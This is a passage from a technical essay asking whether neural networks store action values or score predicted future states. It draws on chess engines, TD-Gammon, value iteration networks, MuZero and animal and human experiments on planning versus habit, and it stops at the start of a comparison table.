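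Without a bonus for variety, training can push a policy towards certainty. An agent that always goes left has a log-probability of 0 for left and minus infinity for right, whatever the true difference between the doors, so these outputs show which door the agent prefers but not by how much.

The identity also changes if the bonus rewards staying close to a reference policy π₀ instead of keeping choices varied. The general form is

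log π(a|s) = log π₀(a|s) + (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Suppose the reference policy goes right nine times in ten. With the same action values and τ = 1, the agent now goes left with probability 0.80. A researcher who ignored the reference policy would infer that the doors' values differ by 1.4 instead of 3.6. This matters for language models, because developers often train them with a penalty for drifting from an earlier version. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use the identity only to motivate looking for values in such models, and call the setting idealised.

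Imitation causes a different problem. A network that copies an expert's moves learns how likely the expert is to choose each one. If the expert never plays the second-best move, that move can get as low a probability as one that loses the queen. Ruoss and colleagues compared how chess networks ranked the legal moves with how Stockfish ranked them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, the network trained on action values scored 0.259 and the one trained to copy Stockfish's best moves scored 0.116. Even the higher score is modest, perhaps because many legal moves are almost equally good or bad.

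One can still read an imitator's outputs as action values, but for a reward that may have little to do with the task. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) proves that the standard way of training a language model on demonstrations is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability. With τ = 1 and Q(s,a) defined as log π(a|s), V(s) = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, and the identity holds. Since V is zero in every state, the Bellman identity makes these the correct action values for a reward of log π(a|s) on every move.

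So an agent that goes through the worse door 97.3% of the time also has action values, about −0.03 for right and −3.63 for left, under an invented reward that penalises going left. Such rewards can be useful, and Li and colleagues improved their models by training them further on rewards recovered this way. But saying that a policy contains action values is uninformative unless the reward is specified, and even then it doesn't explain how the network computes them.

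A policy that learns from a tree search follows another rule. The usual example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy head learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and its value head learns to predict the result of the game (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that these visit counts also approximate the solution of a regularised problem, but with a different penalty.

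The search keeps visiting whichever move has the highest sum of its estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the network favoured beforehand and shrinks with each visit. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) observes that the solution is essentially the policy that makes all these sums equal. If u is their common level and λ is the weight of the bonus, then Q(s,a) + λπ₀(a|s)/π(a|s) = u, which rearranges to

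π(a|s) = λπ₀(a|s) / (u − Q(s,a))

For the two doors, with no prior preference and λ = 1, the shares of visits are 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.973 and 0.027. Applying the softmax identity to these shares would rank the doors correctly but give a difference of 2.0 instead of 3.6.

### Three targets from one chess engine

A 2024 comparison by Ruoss and colleagues shows how much the encoding matters when nearly everything else is the same. They trained three transformers, each with about 9 million parameters, on positions from the same million games. One learned Stockfish's action values, one its state values and one its best moves. The table gives the share of puzzles each player solved, how often it found Stockfish's preferred move, and its playing strength in Elo (the standard chess rating) relative to the network that copied moves.

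| Training target | Puzzles solved | Preferred move found | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of action values in the first three columns comes largely from the amount of data. A position has one state value and one best move, but an action value for every legal move. A million games therefore gave about 1.6 billion action values, but only 55 million state values and 55 million best moves. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on 40 million examples each, the action-value player lost its lead. Its rating differed from the state-value player's by 12 points, well within the 22-point margin of error on each rating.

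The copying network stayed about 250 points behind, which corresponds to scoring roughly 19% against either of the others, even though each of its labels took more computation to produce. Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, but the label included only that move, not the scores. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, though they did not test this.

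Neither value player is evidence that a network compares moves, because code outside the network lists the moves and picks the one with the best score. For the state-value player, that code also produces the position that follows each move.

The action-value network needs that code even to identify legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose among all 1,968 conceivable moves, its top choice was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because it was never trained on illegal moves. The copying network's top choice was legal in 99.5% of them. So only the network without explicit action values could produce a usable list of candidate moves.

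The two value players are equally strong, although the state-value network is given the new position and the action-value network has to judge a move from the old one. The scores fit two explanations of how the action-value network does this. It may work out the new position internally and then evaluate it, which should not be hard in chess, since most moves change only two squares. In that case it would be computing a successor-state value, V(s'), for one candidate move at a time. Or it may have learned direct associations between moves and outcomes, for example that capturing an undefended queen is good.

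The study shows that a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search without any search program running during play. Labelling the full dataset took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, then solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, and 2299 in a tournament against other programs, where the version of Stockfish that produced the labels reached 2711. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because their ratings differ this much between rating pools, and because nobody has tested them in slow games.

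A search must have produced the numbers, but Stockfish did that search before training. Similarly, someone could search the two rooms, work out the values 9 and 5.4, and write them on the doors. An agent that read those values would not be searching. The chess networks did not simply memorise their labels, though, because they also scored positions they had been given no labels for.

### Strong play from a single pass

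Newer networks rely much less on outside code. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. The network's policy head scores every move in one forward pass. Each score measures how well a vector for the square the piece leaves matches a vector for the square it moves to. Playing the highest-scoring move gave a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move.

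This network scores alternative moves in a single pass, which produces a ranked set of candidates. But the head only compares pairs of squares, and nothing in its design represents the position after a move. Any predicted outcomes would have to be represented in earlier layers.

Monroe and colleagues also had the same network choose moves with its value head, by evaluating the position after each legal move. This raised its rating from 2374 to 2466 and its puzzle score from 93.5% to 97.2%, but used about twenty times the computation. The 92-point gap is much smaller than the 264-point gap between state values and copied moves in the equal-data test. This fits Ruoss and colleagues' suspicion about training on preferences over all the moves, but the networks differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

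The remaining gap is some evidence against a complete one-move search inside the policy. If the network had already evaluated every resulting position as well as its value head can, evaluating them again from outside should improve its choice of moves very little. But the policy head learned to predict visit counts, which Miłosz and colleagues call a noisy proxy for the move most likely to win without search. In 71% of the puzzles that their version of the network failed, it ranked the correct move second.

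They then trained it further on games against itself, without search. About 2,000 steps of this training raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength the same or slightly higher. The original network had come close to solving the newly solved puzzles, and training did not recover any solution that it had given a probability below about 0.05. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved the most on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points. A network can therefore score better on puzzles by reordering moves it already rated highly, without looking further ahead.

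### Could accurate scores require look-ahead?

The best argument that these networks search is that they score new positions accurately. Only 14.7% of Ruoss and colleagues' ordinary test positions, and 1.33% of their puzzle positions, also appeared in the training data. In a sharp position, shifting one pawn by a square can turn a winning sacrifice into a losing one. A network that scores both versions correctly must be sensitive to the effects of the following moves, and the most direct way to do this is to represent those moves.

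A network can be sensitive to the consequences of a move without representing them. In one common checkmate, a rook reaches the last row and the enemy king can't escape because its own pawns are in the way. A network can give the rook's move a high score by detecting that the pawns block the king, that the rook has a clear path and that no piece can interfere. These are all facts about the present position. This explanation is less plausible for longer combinations, because they require more and more such patterns, while a network that looked ahead could reuse the same few operations.

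Performance on long combinations is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. The network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 77% of puzzles in which checkmate takes four moves. This is impressive for single forward passes and makes some look-ahead more plausible. But the network could solve these puzzles without working out all four moves in advance, because it runs again for each move and only has to find the next one.

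The networks' mistakes are evidence against search. Chess masters who reviewed games by the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that networks without search make tactical errors that a search engine would not. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network also dropped from 2054 to 1539 when the pieces on the back row started in shuffled positions. The rules for moving pieces are almost unchanged in this variant, so the rating of a network that relied mainly on calculating moves should have dropped less. But a network with a shallow search could make all these errors, since its search might stop too early and its evaluator might fail in unfamiliar positions.

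Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. They reasoned that a search needs sequential steps and that deeper networks can perform more of them. The networks solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They conclude that depth matters but that the gains level off at around 16 layers.

With 1,000 puzzles, each of the last three figures has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the levelling off may already begin at 8 layers. The fall between 2 and 4 layers is far too large to be sampling error, and no account of search predicts it, which suggests that something went wrong in individual training runs. The deeper networks had narrower layers, to keep the number of parameters the same, so the loss of width could have cancelled a benefit from extra steps.

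The large gain from 4 to 8 layers suggests that good scores require computation in several stages. Pattern recognition works in stages as search does, such as finding which squares each piece attacks, then which pieces are pinned, then which captures are safe. The plateau is evidence against a search that goes deeper whenever it has more layers, but a search that always looked two or three moves ahead would produce a plateau too. So the experiment does little to distinguish search from pattern recognition.

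*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* trained a chess network to predict future moves and positions as well as its next move. It presents the results as evidence that look-ahead information is still important for choosing moves. If ordinary training on moves already produced all the useful look-ahead, this extra training should have added little.

The strongest of these networks plausibly do some short look-ahead, but the reason to think so is their accuracy, not their action values. The same argument applies equally to the state-value network of Ruoss and colleagues, which played as well when trained on the same amount of data, and to policy networks that never learned action values. If an action-value network does look ahead, it should represent the position after the move it is scoring, and changing that representation should change the score.

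## What would show that a network scores predicted future states?

The value of an action and the value of the state it leads to are often the same number. Suppose an action has only one possible result and brings no immediate reward, and the agent does not discount. The Bellman identity then reduces to

Q(s,a) = V(s')

Every chess move that does not end the game meets these conditions, except that the value's sign flips because the opponent moves next. So a probe that recovers a score for each move from a chess network can't show which of the two quantities the network computed.

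Discounting hardly helps to distinguish action values from the values of predicted states. In the two-room example the action values are 9 and 5.4 and the rooms are worth 10 and 6, but each action value is just 0.9 times the value of the room, and a linear probe can absorb that factor into its weights. A fixed penalty for every step doesn't help either, because it lowers all the action values equally. The two kinds of value can be told apart only when immediate rewards differ between actions. If using the left door carries a penalty of 5, Q(S,left) falls to 4, below the 5.4 for right, while V(A) is still 10 and V(B) still 6. A researcher who finds 10 and 6 in the activations of an agent that is about to go right knows that these are not its action values. But the network could still have memorized them, since training might have associated 10 with the left door and 6 with the right one without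 the network ever representing either room.

A network with stored values maps the situation and the action directly to a score. A network that scores predicted states first computes the predicted state, s' = T(s,a), and then applies V to it, giving V(T(s,a)). The two networks can produce the same score for every input and differ only in the steps between input and score.

### Four observations

An agent that evaluates both doors has to represent room B even when it goes left, so a probe on its activations at S should be able to read facts about B, such as what the room contains. An agent with stored values doesn't need those facts, so the probe should find nothing about B beyond what is visible from S.

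This test can give a false positive. Any correct prediction of room B must follow from the situation at S, so a powerful enough probe can make the prediction itself. In chess, a probe could get nearly all of the next position right by copying the present one. A fair test would count only the squares that change, and would compare the result with the same probe on an untrained network. A network may also represent outcomes without ever scoring them, for instance because its training included predicting the next observation. The test can also give a false negative if the network represents outcomes in a form that the probe can't read.

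If the scores depend on the predicted rooms, the rooms should also become readable at an earlier layer than the scores. If the network uses stored values instead, the scores can appear before any predicted outcome, and a prediction that appears later may simply follow from the choice. However, many searches start from a rough guess about which actions are good and then improve it. A probe would find that guess in an early layer, before any predicted outcome, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not search. Cases where the final score differs from the first guess are informative because a researcher can check whether the predicted outcome appeared before the correction.

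A more direct test is to change a predicted outcome. Suppose the agent is at S, and a researcher replaces the network's representation of room B with that of a room worth 20. If the network scores predicted states, the score for right should rise from 5.4 to 18, the score for left should stay at 9, and the agent should go right. In a network with stored values, the score for right should not change, because it does not depend on a representation of the room.

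This test can go wrong in several ways. Probabilities have to add up to one, so raising another action's score lowers the probability of going left even if the score for going left doesn't change. The researcher therefore has to measure the scores before the softmax. If two actions lead to the same state, their scores should change together. An edit that raises the reading of a value probe may also change an action's score directly, rather than by changing a predicted outcome. It is safer to change a fact about the room and check that the score moves by the right amount. A room worth 8 should give a score of 7.2, and a room worth 3 should give 2.7.

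Finally, the same probe should work on both real and predicted states. The researcher trains a probe for V with the agent standing in various rooms, then applies it, without retraining, to the representations of A and B while the agent is at S. The probe should give 10 for A and 6 for B. A network with stored values has no such representations.

The chosen action is a poor test case here because its outcome is usually worth about as much as the present situation. A probe that was really reading V(S) = 9 would be nearly right for room A, and the error would be clear only for the rejected room. A negative result can also mislead, because a network might use different formats to evaluate present and predicted positions.

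The intervention is the most informative of the four tests, because the other three can all be positive in a network that predicts outcomes and then ignores them. But it only works if researchers can find the predicted outcome and change it without changing anything else. It is useful to ask whether systems built to plan would pass these tests, because we already know from their designs what they compute.

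### Scoring the position after a move

The simplest such system keeps the prediction outside the network. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network that learned by playing against itself. After each dice roll, the program scores every legal move (about 20 on average) and plays the one whose resulting position has the highest expected outcome. Training moved the network's estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next, and towards the actual result at the end of the game.

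The network scores afterstates, which are positions where the player has moved but the opponent has not yet rolled the dice. An afterstate's value already averages over the possible rolls, so the value of a move equals the value of its afterstate even though backgammon is a game of chance. The equality between Q(s,a) and the value of what follows can therefore also hold in tasks that are not deterministic. Afterstates also reduce how much the network has to learn, because different moves from different positions can lead to the same afterstate, and whatever the network learns about it applies to all of them.

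TD-Gammon played very well with this shallow comparison. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players. Later versions searched two moves deep, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Like the chess player built on state values, the system passes all four tests only if one counts the program and the network together.

### Planning without a list of candidates

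Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, put the planning inside the network. Their main task was to find a route across a grid with obstacles, given a picture of the map. The network first turns the picture into a reward for each cell. It then repeats one update for all the cells at once:

V(s) ← max [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

where the maximum is over the actions. Convolution, the standard operation of image networks, applies the same small set of weights at every location, and here it computes the sum over neighbouring cells. Each action has its own set of weights, so the result is an action value for every action in every cell.

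In a corridor where the step into the goal earns a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the cell next to the goal gets a value of 10 in the first round, the cell behind it gets 9 in the second, and the one behind that gets 8.1 in the third. Value spreads outwards from the goal until it reaches the agent, so larger maps need more rounds. A small output network then takes the action values at the agent's cell as input and selects a move.

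Tamar and colleagues trained this network and two ordinary image networks to imitate shortest routes, and tested them on maps that were not used in training. The table gives the share of routes that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
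| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The three networks matched the expert's single moves about equally well, even on the largest grid, but the ordinary networks made their errors where errors mattered more. Tamar and colleagues concede that a large enough reactive network could in principle learn the right move for every map, given enough data. The gap is therefore evidence about what networks learn easily from limited data, and a high success rate on new maps could not by itself prove that a network plans.

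Sharing weights between rounds also helped. On the 16 × 16 grid, a version with separate weights for each round reached 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, it reached 91.9%, compared with 98.2% for the version with shared weights. A transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it lacks this advantage, though the difference here was modest.

A value iteration network would do badly on some of the four tests. It gives every cell a value, including cells the agent will never visit, rather than generating a particular future and then scoring it. The values and action scores develop together over the rounds, so neither comes first. If a researcher raised the value of one cell midway, later rounds would spread the change to every cell with a good route through it, and the scores of several actions could rise. Even a probe for correct transitions would fail, because the learned transitions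 are the same everywhere and so ignore walls. The network avoids obstacles because it has learned to give them a large negative reward.

Almost all the planning happens while the values spread, before the last step. One could still describe that step as a comparison of neighbouring cells by value, which is a search one move deep.

### Tree search inside a network

*Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, by Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), describes a network that is much closer to generate-and-evaluate search. It copies the steps of Monte Carlo tree search but learns how to carry them out. Starting from the present state, it follows simulated moves until it reaches a state it has not examined. An embedding network turns that state into a vector. A second network passes information from this vector back along the path, updating the vector of each earlier state. After a fixed number of simulations,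 a readout network chooses a move from the vector of the present state. An exact simulator of the game computes the result of each simulated move, so the network does not have to learn the transitions.

With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of Sokoban levels. Ordinary tree search with a value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed 20 times as many to match that 84%. Adding a policy network to the tree search raised its solve rate to about 65%.

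Guez and colleagues also trained a control network with a sham simulator, in which every move leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing (T(s,a) = s and r(s,a) = 0). The control had the same design, number of parameters and amount of computation, but no information about what the moves would lead to. It did clearly worse, so the original network's advantage came from the simulated outcomes, not from extra computation. This result is easier to interpret than the effect of deleting part of a network, which can hurt performance for many reasons. But the method requires training a second network, and it shows only that simulated outcomes are useful in this design, not that another trained network uses them.

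MCTSnets pass back vectors instead of single numbers, which Guez and colleagues credit for part of the improvement over ordinary tree search. A probe for V(s') might find a value in these vectors, but the network's choice could depend on other information in them. Editing one outcome could also affect several scores, because the vectors guide later simulations.

### When the predicted state need not resemble the real one

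*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which also learns its transition model. One network turns the observation into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(observation). A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and a reward. A prediction network f gives action probabilities and a value for any hidden state, whether it came from a real observation or from the dynamics network, so MuZero scores predicted states by design. A tree search uses all three networks, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

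Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same kind of network with Q-learning, replacing the policy and value outputs with action values and removing the search. In the video game Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suspect that search helped mainly by giving the network better targets to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about which encoding is better for choosing a move.

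MuZero's training requires a hidden state to yield the right rewards, values and action probabilities, but not to match the real state. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it gives the correct Bellman updates for some set of policies and value functions, even if it is wrong in other ways. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) discusses how this idea may help explain the success of value iteration networks and MuZero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as policies and value functions are added, until only the true model is left.

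In the two-room example, a value-equivalent model could represent room A by only the number 10. A probe for the room's contents would then fail, even though the agent predicts and evaluates correctly. But it is hard to say how such a prediction differs from a stored action value, because it contains only its own score and leaves the evaluator nothing to evaluate. The two differ only if the network can do more with the predicted state, such as work out what the agent would do there or what would come after it.

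Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what MuZero's hidden states contain. They trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, together with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the boards decoded from predicted states were accurate a few moves ahead but blurred by 20 moves ahead. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball were often blurred or missing. Training the decoder with MuZero pushed the hidden states to be readable, so those of an ordinary MuZero network may be harder to read.

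Guei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the hidden states from real observations often diverged from those produced by the dynamics network. In the test with a single readout, a probe trained on real states could therefore fail on predicted ones, even though MuZero's own evaluator handles both.

Predicted states are hardest to identify for actions the network rejected. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards that MuZero predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually earned. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error. When MuZero searched without guidance from its policy network, the search failed completely in two of the three games. It did better with guidance, partly because the policy kept the search close to actions for which the model was accurate. So the predictions for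 rejected actions, which are the best evidence that the network compared actions, may also be the least accurate. A researcher who finds only a garbled prediction for a rejected action cannot conclude that the network ignored that action.

### A chess network trained to predict the future

DiffuSearch, the network in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, has no search program around it. It is designed to produce its next move together with the three positions and three moves that follow. It uses diffusion, a method of generating data by gradually removing noise. The network starts with noise in place of these moves and positions, fills in a guess for everything, resets the guesses it gives the lowest probability, and repeats this for 20 rounds. The next move and the predicted future can therefore each change in response to the other.

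The paper compares it with networks of the same architecture, all trained on positions from 10,000 games. Accuracy is how often a player chose Stockfish's preferred move.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the best move | 1075 | 4.0% | 22.1% |
| State values, one move ahead | 1028 | 12.2% | 21.5% |
| Action values | 1294 | 12.7% | 31.5% |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 1186 | 6.9% | 27.3% |
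| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.5% | 41.3% |

With 100,000 games, DiffuSearch was still 528 Elo points ahead of the copying network. The tree search used value and policy networks trained on little data, so its poor result doesn't show that tree search performs poorly in general.

Further experiments varied what the network had to predict. Predicting future moves without positions lowered accuracy to 15.1%, below the copying network. Accuracy was 39.5% when the network predicted random legal moves and the positions they led to, and 22.7% when the positions were random too. So about nine tenths of the improvement came from learning how moves change the board, and very little from seeing good future moves.

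DiffuSearch may use its predicted positions to choose a move, or learning the effects of moves may have given it better internal features, with the predictions themselves a by-product. One result favours the first explanation. When the network had to output the move and the whole future at once, without repeated revision, accuracy was only 20.6%, although it had the same information to learn from. But that method may be harder to train. A better test would be changing a predicted position midway through the revisions and seeing whether the chosen move changes.

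DiffuSearch probably does look ahead, but it can do so without comparing possible futures. To calculate a move's exact probability, it would have to add up the probabilities of all the futures that could follow. Instead, it looks for the single most likely combination of move and future, and it trained only on the best line of play. It may draft and discard alternatives during the 20 rounds, but its accuracy alone can't establish that. Adding values to the predicted sequence did not improve accuracy (40.7% with values, 41.3% without). Values are of little use for choosing when there is only one candidate, and the paper suggests that they didn't help because the network trained on one best future instead of all possible ones.

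### Stored predictions

A network can also predict outcomes without working them out. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

M(s,s') = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s') | s₀ = s]

Here E is the average over possible futures, t counts the moves from now, and 1(sₜ = s') is 1 if the agent is in s' at time t and 0 otherwise. If R(s') is the reward the agent collects in s', the value of the present state is

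V(s) = Σ M(s,s') R(s')

For the agent that tosses a coin at S, M is 0.45 for each room, half of 0.9. Multiplying by the rewards gives the state value, 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 7.2. The agent can learn M by trial and error, much as it learns action values. After each step, it moves M(s,·) towards a count of 1 for the present state plus γ times the stored visits from the next state.

If the agent stores expected visits for each action separately, M is 0.9 for room A after going left and 0.9 for room B after going right. Multiplying by the rewards gives the correct action values, 9 and 5.4. Changing the reward in room A affects the action values immediately, which is why some reward-change experiments cannot distinguish this method from planning. The method would also pass most of the four tests, because the network represents the outcomes of both doors, represents them before it has the scores,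 and changing the expected visits for one door changes only that door's score.

But the agent never works out which states lead to which. Its predictions are averages over its past behavior. Suppose room A has a second exit that the agent has never used, leading to a hall, and someone puts a reward of 20 in the hall. A search that included this exit would count both the 10 in room A and the 20 in the hall, giving going left a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 20 = 25.2. The stored forecast predicts zero visits to the hall, so the reward there adds nothing and the value stays at 9.

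An intervention could distinguish the two methods in an agent that uses the hall. If the agent predicts the hall by first predicting room A, then removing its prediction of room A should also remove its prediction of the hall. In a successor representation, the expected visits to A and to the hall are separate numbers, so deleting one leaves the other in place. The action-by-action version compares outcomes with a common standard but doesn't generate them, so whether to call it a one-step search is partly a matter of definition.

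### A forecast of the chosen future

An agent might also decide to go left by habit and then predict room A, perhaps to prepare for its next move. A probe would find a predicted state and could read a real successor-state value, V(A) = 10, even though the agent has not compared any options. The Sokoban network may work this way, because its plans need not include alternatives.

If a researcher makes room A look worthless in the agent's forecast and the agent goes right instead, it may have compared the two rooms, or it may have a rule of trying something else whenever the forecast is bad. The value of A at which the agent switches is more informative than the switch itself. An agent that compares the rooms should stop choosing the left door when the discounted value of A falls below 5.4. If the researcher also lowers the value of room B from 6 to 2, it should switch at 1.8. An agent that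 only checks whether its plan is good enough should switch at the same point in both cases.

### What successor-state values establish

If a network passes these tests, researchers need only show selection to establish that it performs a generate-and-evaluate search. The scores may still make little difference to its behaviour. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well when it chose moves with its policy network alone, and that searching longer improved its play only slightly. In most situations, such a search confirms the choice the network would have made anyway. Researchers should therefore look for selection where the network's first guess and the predicted outcomes disagree, which is also the best place to test a chess network such as Leela's.

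Values for predicted states are weak evidence of how far ahead a network looks. The network may value room A at 10 because it predicted events all the way to the payment, or because it had already learned the room's value. The first version of TD-Gammon looked only one move ahead and relied on its learned evaluator for everything beyond that.

A lack of separate candidates doesn't rule out planning either. The next table applies the four tests to the systems whose designs are known.

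| System | Represents rejected outcomes | Outcomes come before scores | Changing one outcome changes one score | One evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon with its program | Yes, outside the network | Yes | Yes, unless two moves lead to the same position | Yes |
| Value iteration network | Only as cells on a map | No, they develop together | No, the change spreads | Yes, one update rule for every cell |
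| MCTSnet | Yes, if it simulates them | Yes | Not always, since later simulations may change | Yes |
| MuZero | Yes, if it simulates them, but perhaps unreadably | Yes, apart from a first guess | Not always, since later simulations may change | Yes |
| DiffuSearch | Not necessarily | No, move and future develop together | Not applicable with one future | None needed |

Only the backgammon program clearly meets all four observations, because ordinary code produces its predicted positions and the network scores each one separately. A researcher who required all four would class the value iteration network as reactive, even though it planned successful routes on 97% of the largest maps.

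## Can behaviour and brain recordings separate stored values from computed ones?

Psychologists were changing outcomes and watching whether behaviour changed at once long before anyone could edit a predicted outcome inside a network. In the two-room example, an agent that searches will switch doors as soon as it is told that the payment in room A has fallen from 10 to 2, while one that relies on stored action values will go left again.

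### Devaluing an outcome

The animal version of this test is called outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. In the final test the levers deliver nothing, so the animal can't learn from the pellets which lever is now worse. An animal that predicts the pellets should prefer the lever whose flavour is still good, while one that relies on stored values should press both equally. The second lever is a control, since illness or missing pellets might reduce pressing in general.

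Animals usually press less for food they no longer want if they have only recently learned the action, but after long training under some conditions they may keep pressing. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both a model-based and a model-free system, and that the one with the more certain estimates controls the action. On this account, long training produces habits because it makes the stored values more reliable.

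Devaluation is informative in animals because the change in reward is new to them. The test is harder to use on a trained network whose weights no longer change, because the network can get information about a new reward only from its input. If room A always gave a reward of 10 during training and the input doesn't state the reward, the network gets no information about the change. If the rewards varied during training and a sign on each door displayed them, a reactive policy could learn to head for the larger number and pass the test without predicting anything.

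### The two-step task

Devaluation happens only once per experiment. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that poses a similar challenge on every trial. It resembles the two-room example with unreliable doors. A participant first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other one 30%. Each second stage offers two options, which sometimes pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning. Seventeen people did 201 trials each.

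Trials with a rare transition help distinguish simple reinforcement from model-based choice. Suppose the left door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the right door does the reverse. A participant who thinks each room gives a win half the time goes left, lands in B, and wins. Simple reinforcement makes going left more likely, because going left ended in a win. A participant who uses the transition model instead raises the estimate for B, say from 0.5 to 0.6. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so winning after going left is a reason to go right next time. The sign of model-based choice is therefore that a win makes participants more likely to repeat their choice after a common transition and less likely to repeat it after a rare one.

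The participants used both model-free and model-based values. After a win, 14 of the 17 were more likely to repeat their first choice, 10 showed the model-based signature, and 7 showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

They also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, follows reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and received reward. These errors reflected both stored (model-free) and computed (model-based) values, and the model-based share was larger in people whose choices relied more on the model. This contradicted the standard view that a separate model-free learner produces the errors, in which case they should ignore which transitions are common. The brain may therefore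 combine the two kinds of value before it learns from them. However, a scanner averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether the same neurons carry both.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues objected that a model-free learner can produce the signature if it represents its situation differently from how the experimenter does. In their first example, the learner treats how the last trial ended as a cue. It learns separate action values for trials that follow a win in A, a loss in A, a win in B and a loss in B. Through ordinary trial and error, it settles on fixed rules, such as going left after a win in A and right after a win in B. If it goes left, lands in B and wins, it goes right next time, as a planner would, without ever predicting where a door leads.

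The second example from Akam and colleagues keeps a running estimate of which room is currently more likely to give a reward and has one habit for each case. They tested it on a simplified task with 80% reliable transitions and no second choice. One room gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rooms took turns being the better one. The strategy won about as often as a planner, which won 64.9% of trials, while simple reinforcement won 59.4%. In the original task, planning and simple reinforcement both won about 56%, and guessing wins 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brings no advantage in the original task, so that task gives people little reason to plan.

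Better statistical analysis can distinguish some of these imitators from planners. The first agent reacts only to the most recent trial, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier ones, so an analysis that includes earlier trials can tell them apart. The second agent looks like a planner even in that analysis. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but this works only if the researcher has thought of the right alternative model. They accept that people who know the structure of the task do plan, but worry more about animals, which often train for so long that they could discover the shortcuts.

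A recurrent network, which carries activity over from one moment to the next, could also discover these strategies. In 2018, Wang and colleagues trained one on a two-step task with a model-free actor-critic method, then froze its weights. Its choices still adapted from trial to trial, because its activity retained recent events, and they showed the model-based signature. Those choices could mean that the network learned to plan, or that it learned to track the better room and respond by habit.

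### Changing the rewards and changing the doors

Changing the transitions can distinguish an agent that recomputes the consequences of its actions from one that stores a successor representation. Suppose the payments stay at 10 and 6, but someone swaps the rooms behind the doors and tells the agent. Only an agent that recomputes the consequences will choose the door that now leads to the higher payment. An agent with a successor representation responds correctly to a new payment but not to the swap, because its stored expected visits still connect the left door with room A.

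| Agent | Room A's payment falls to 2 | The rooms behind the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
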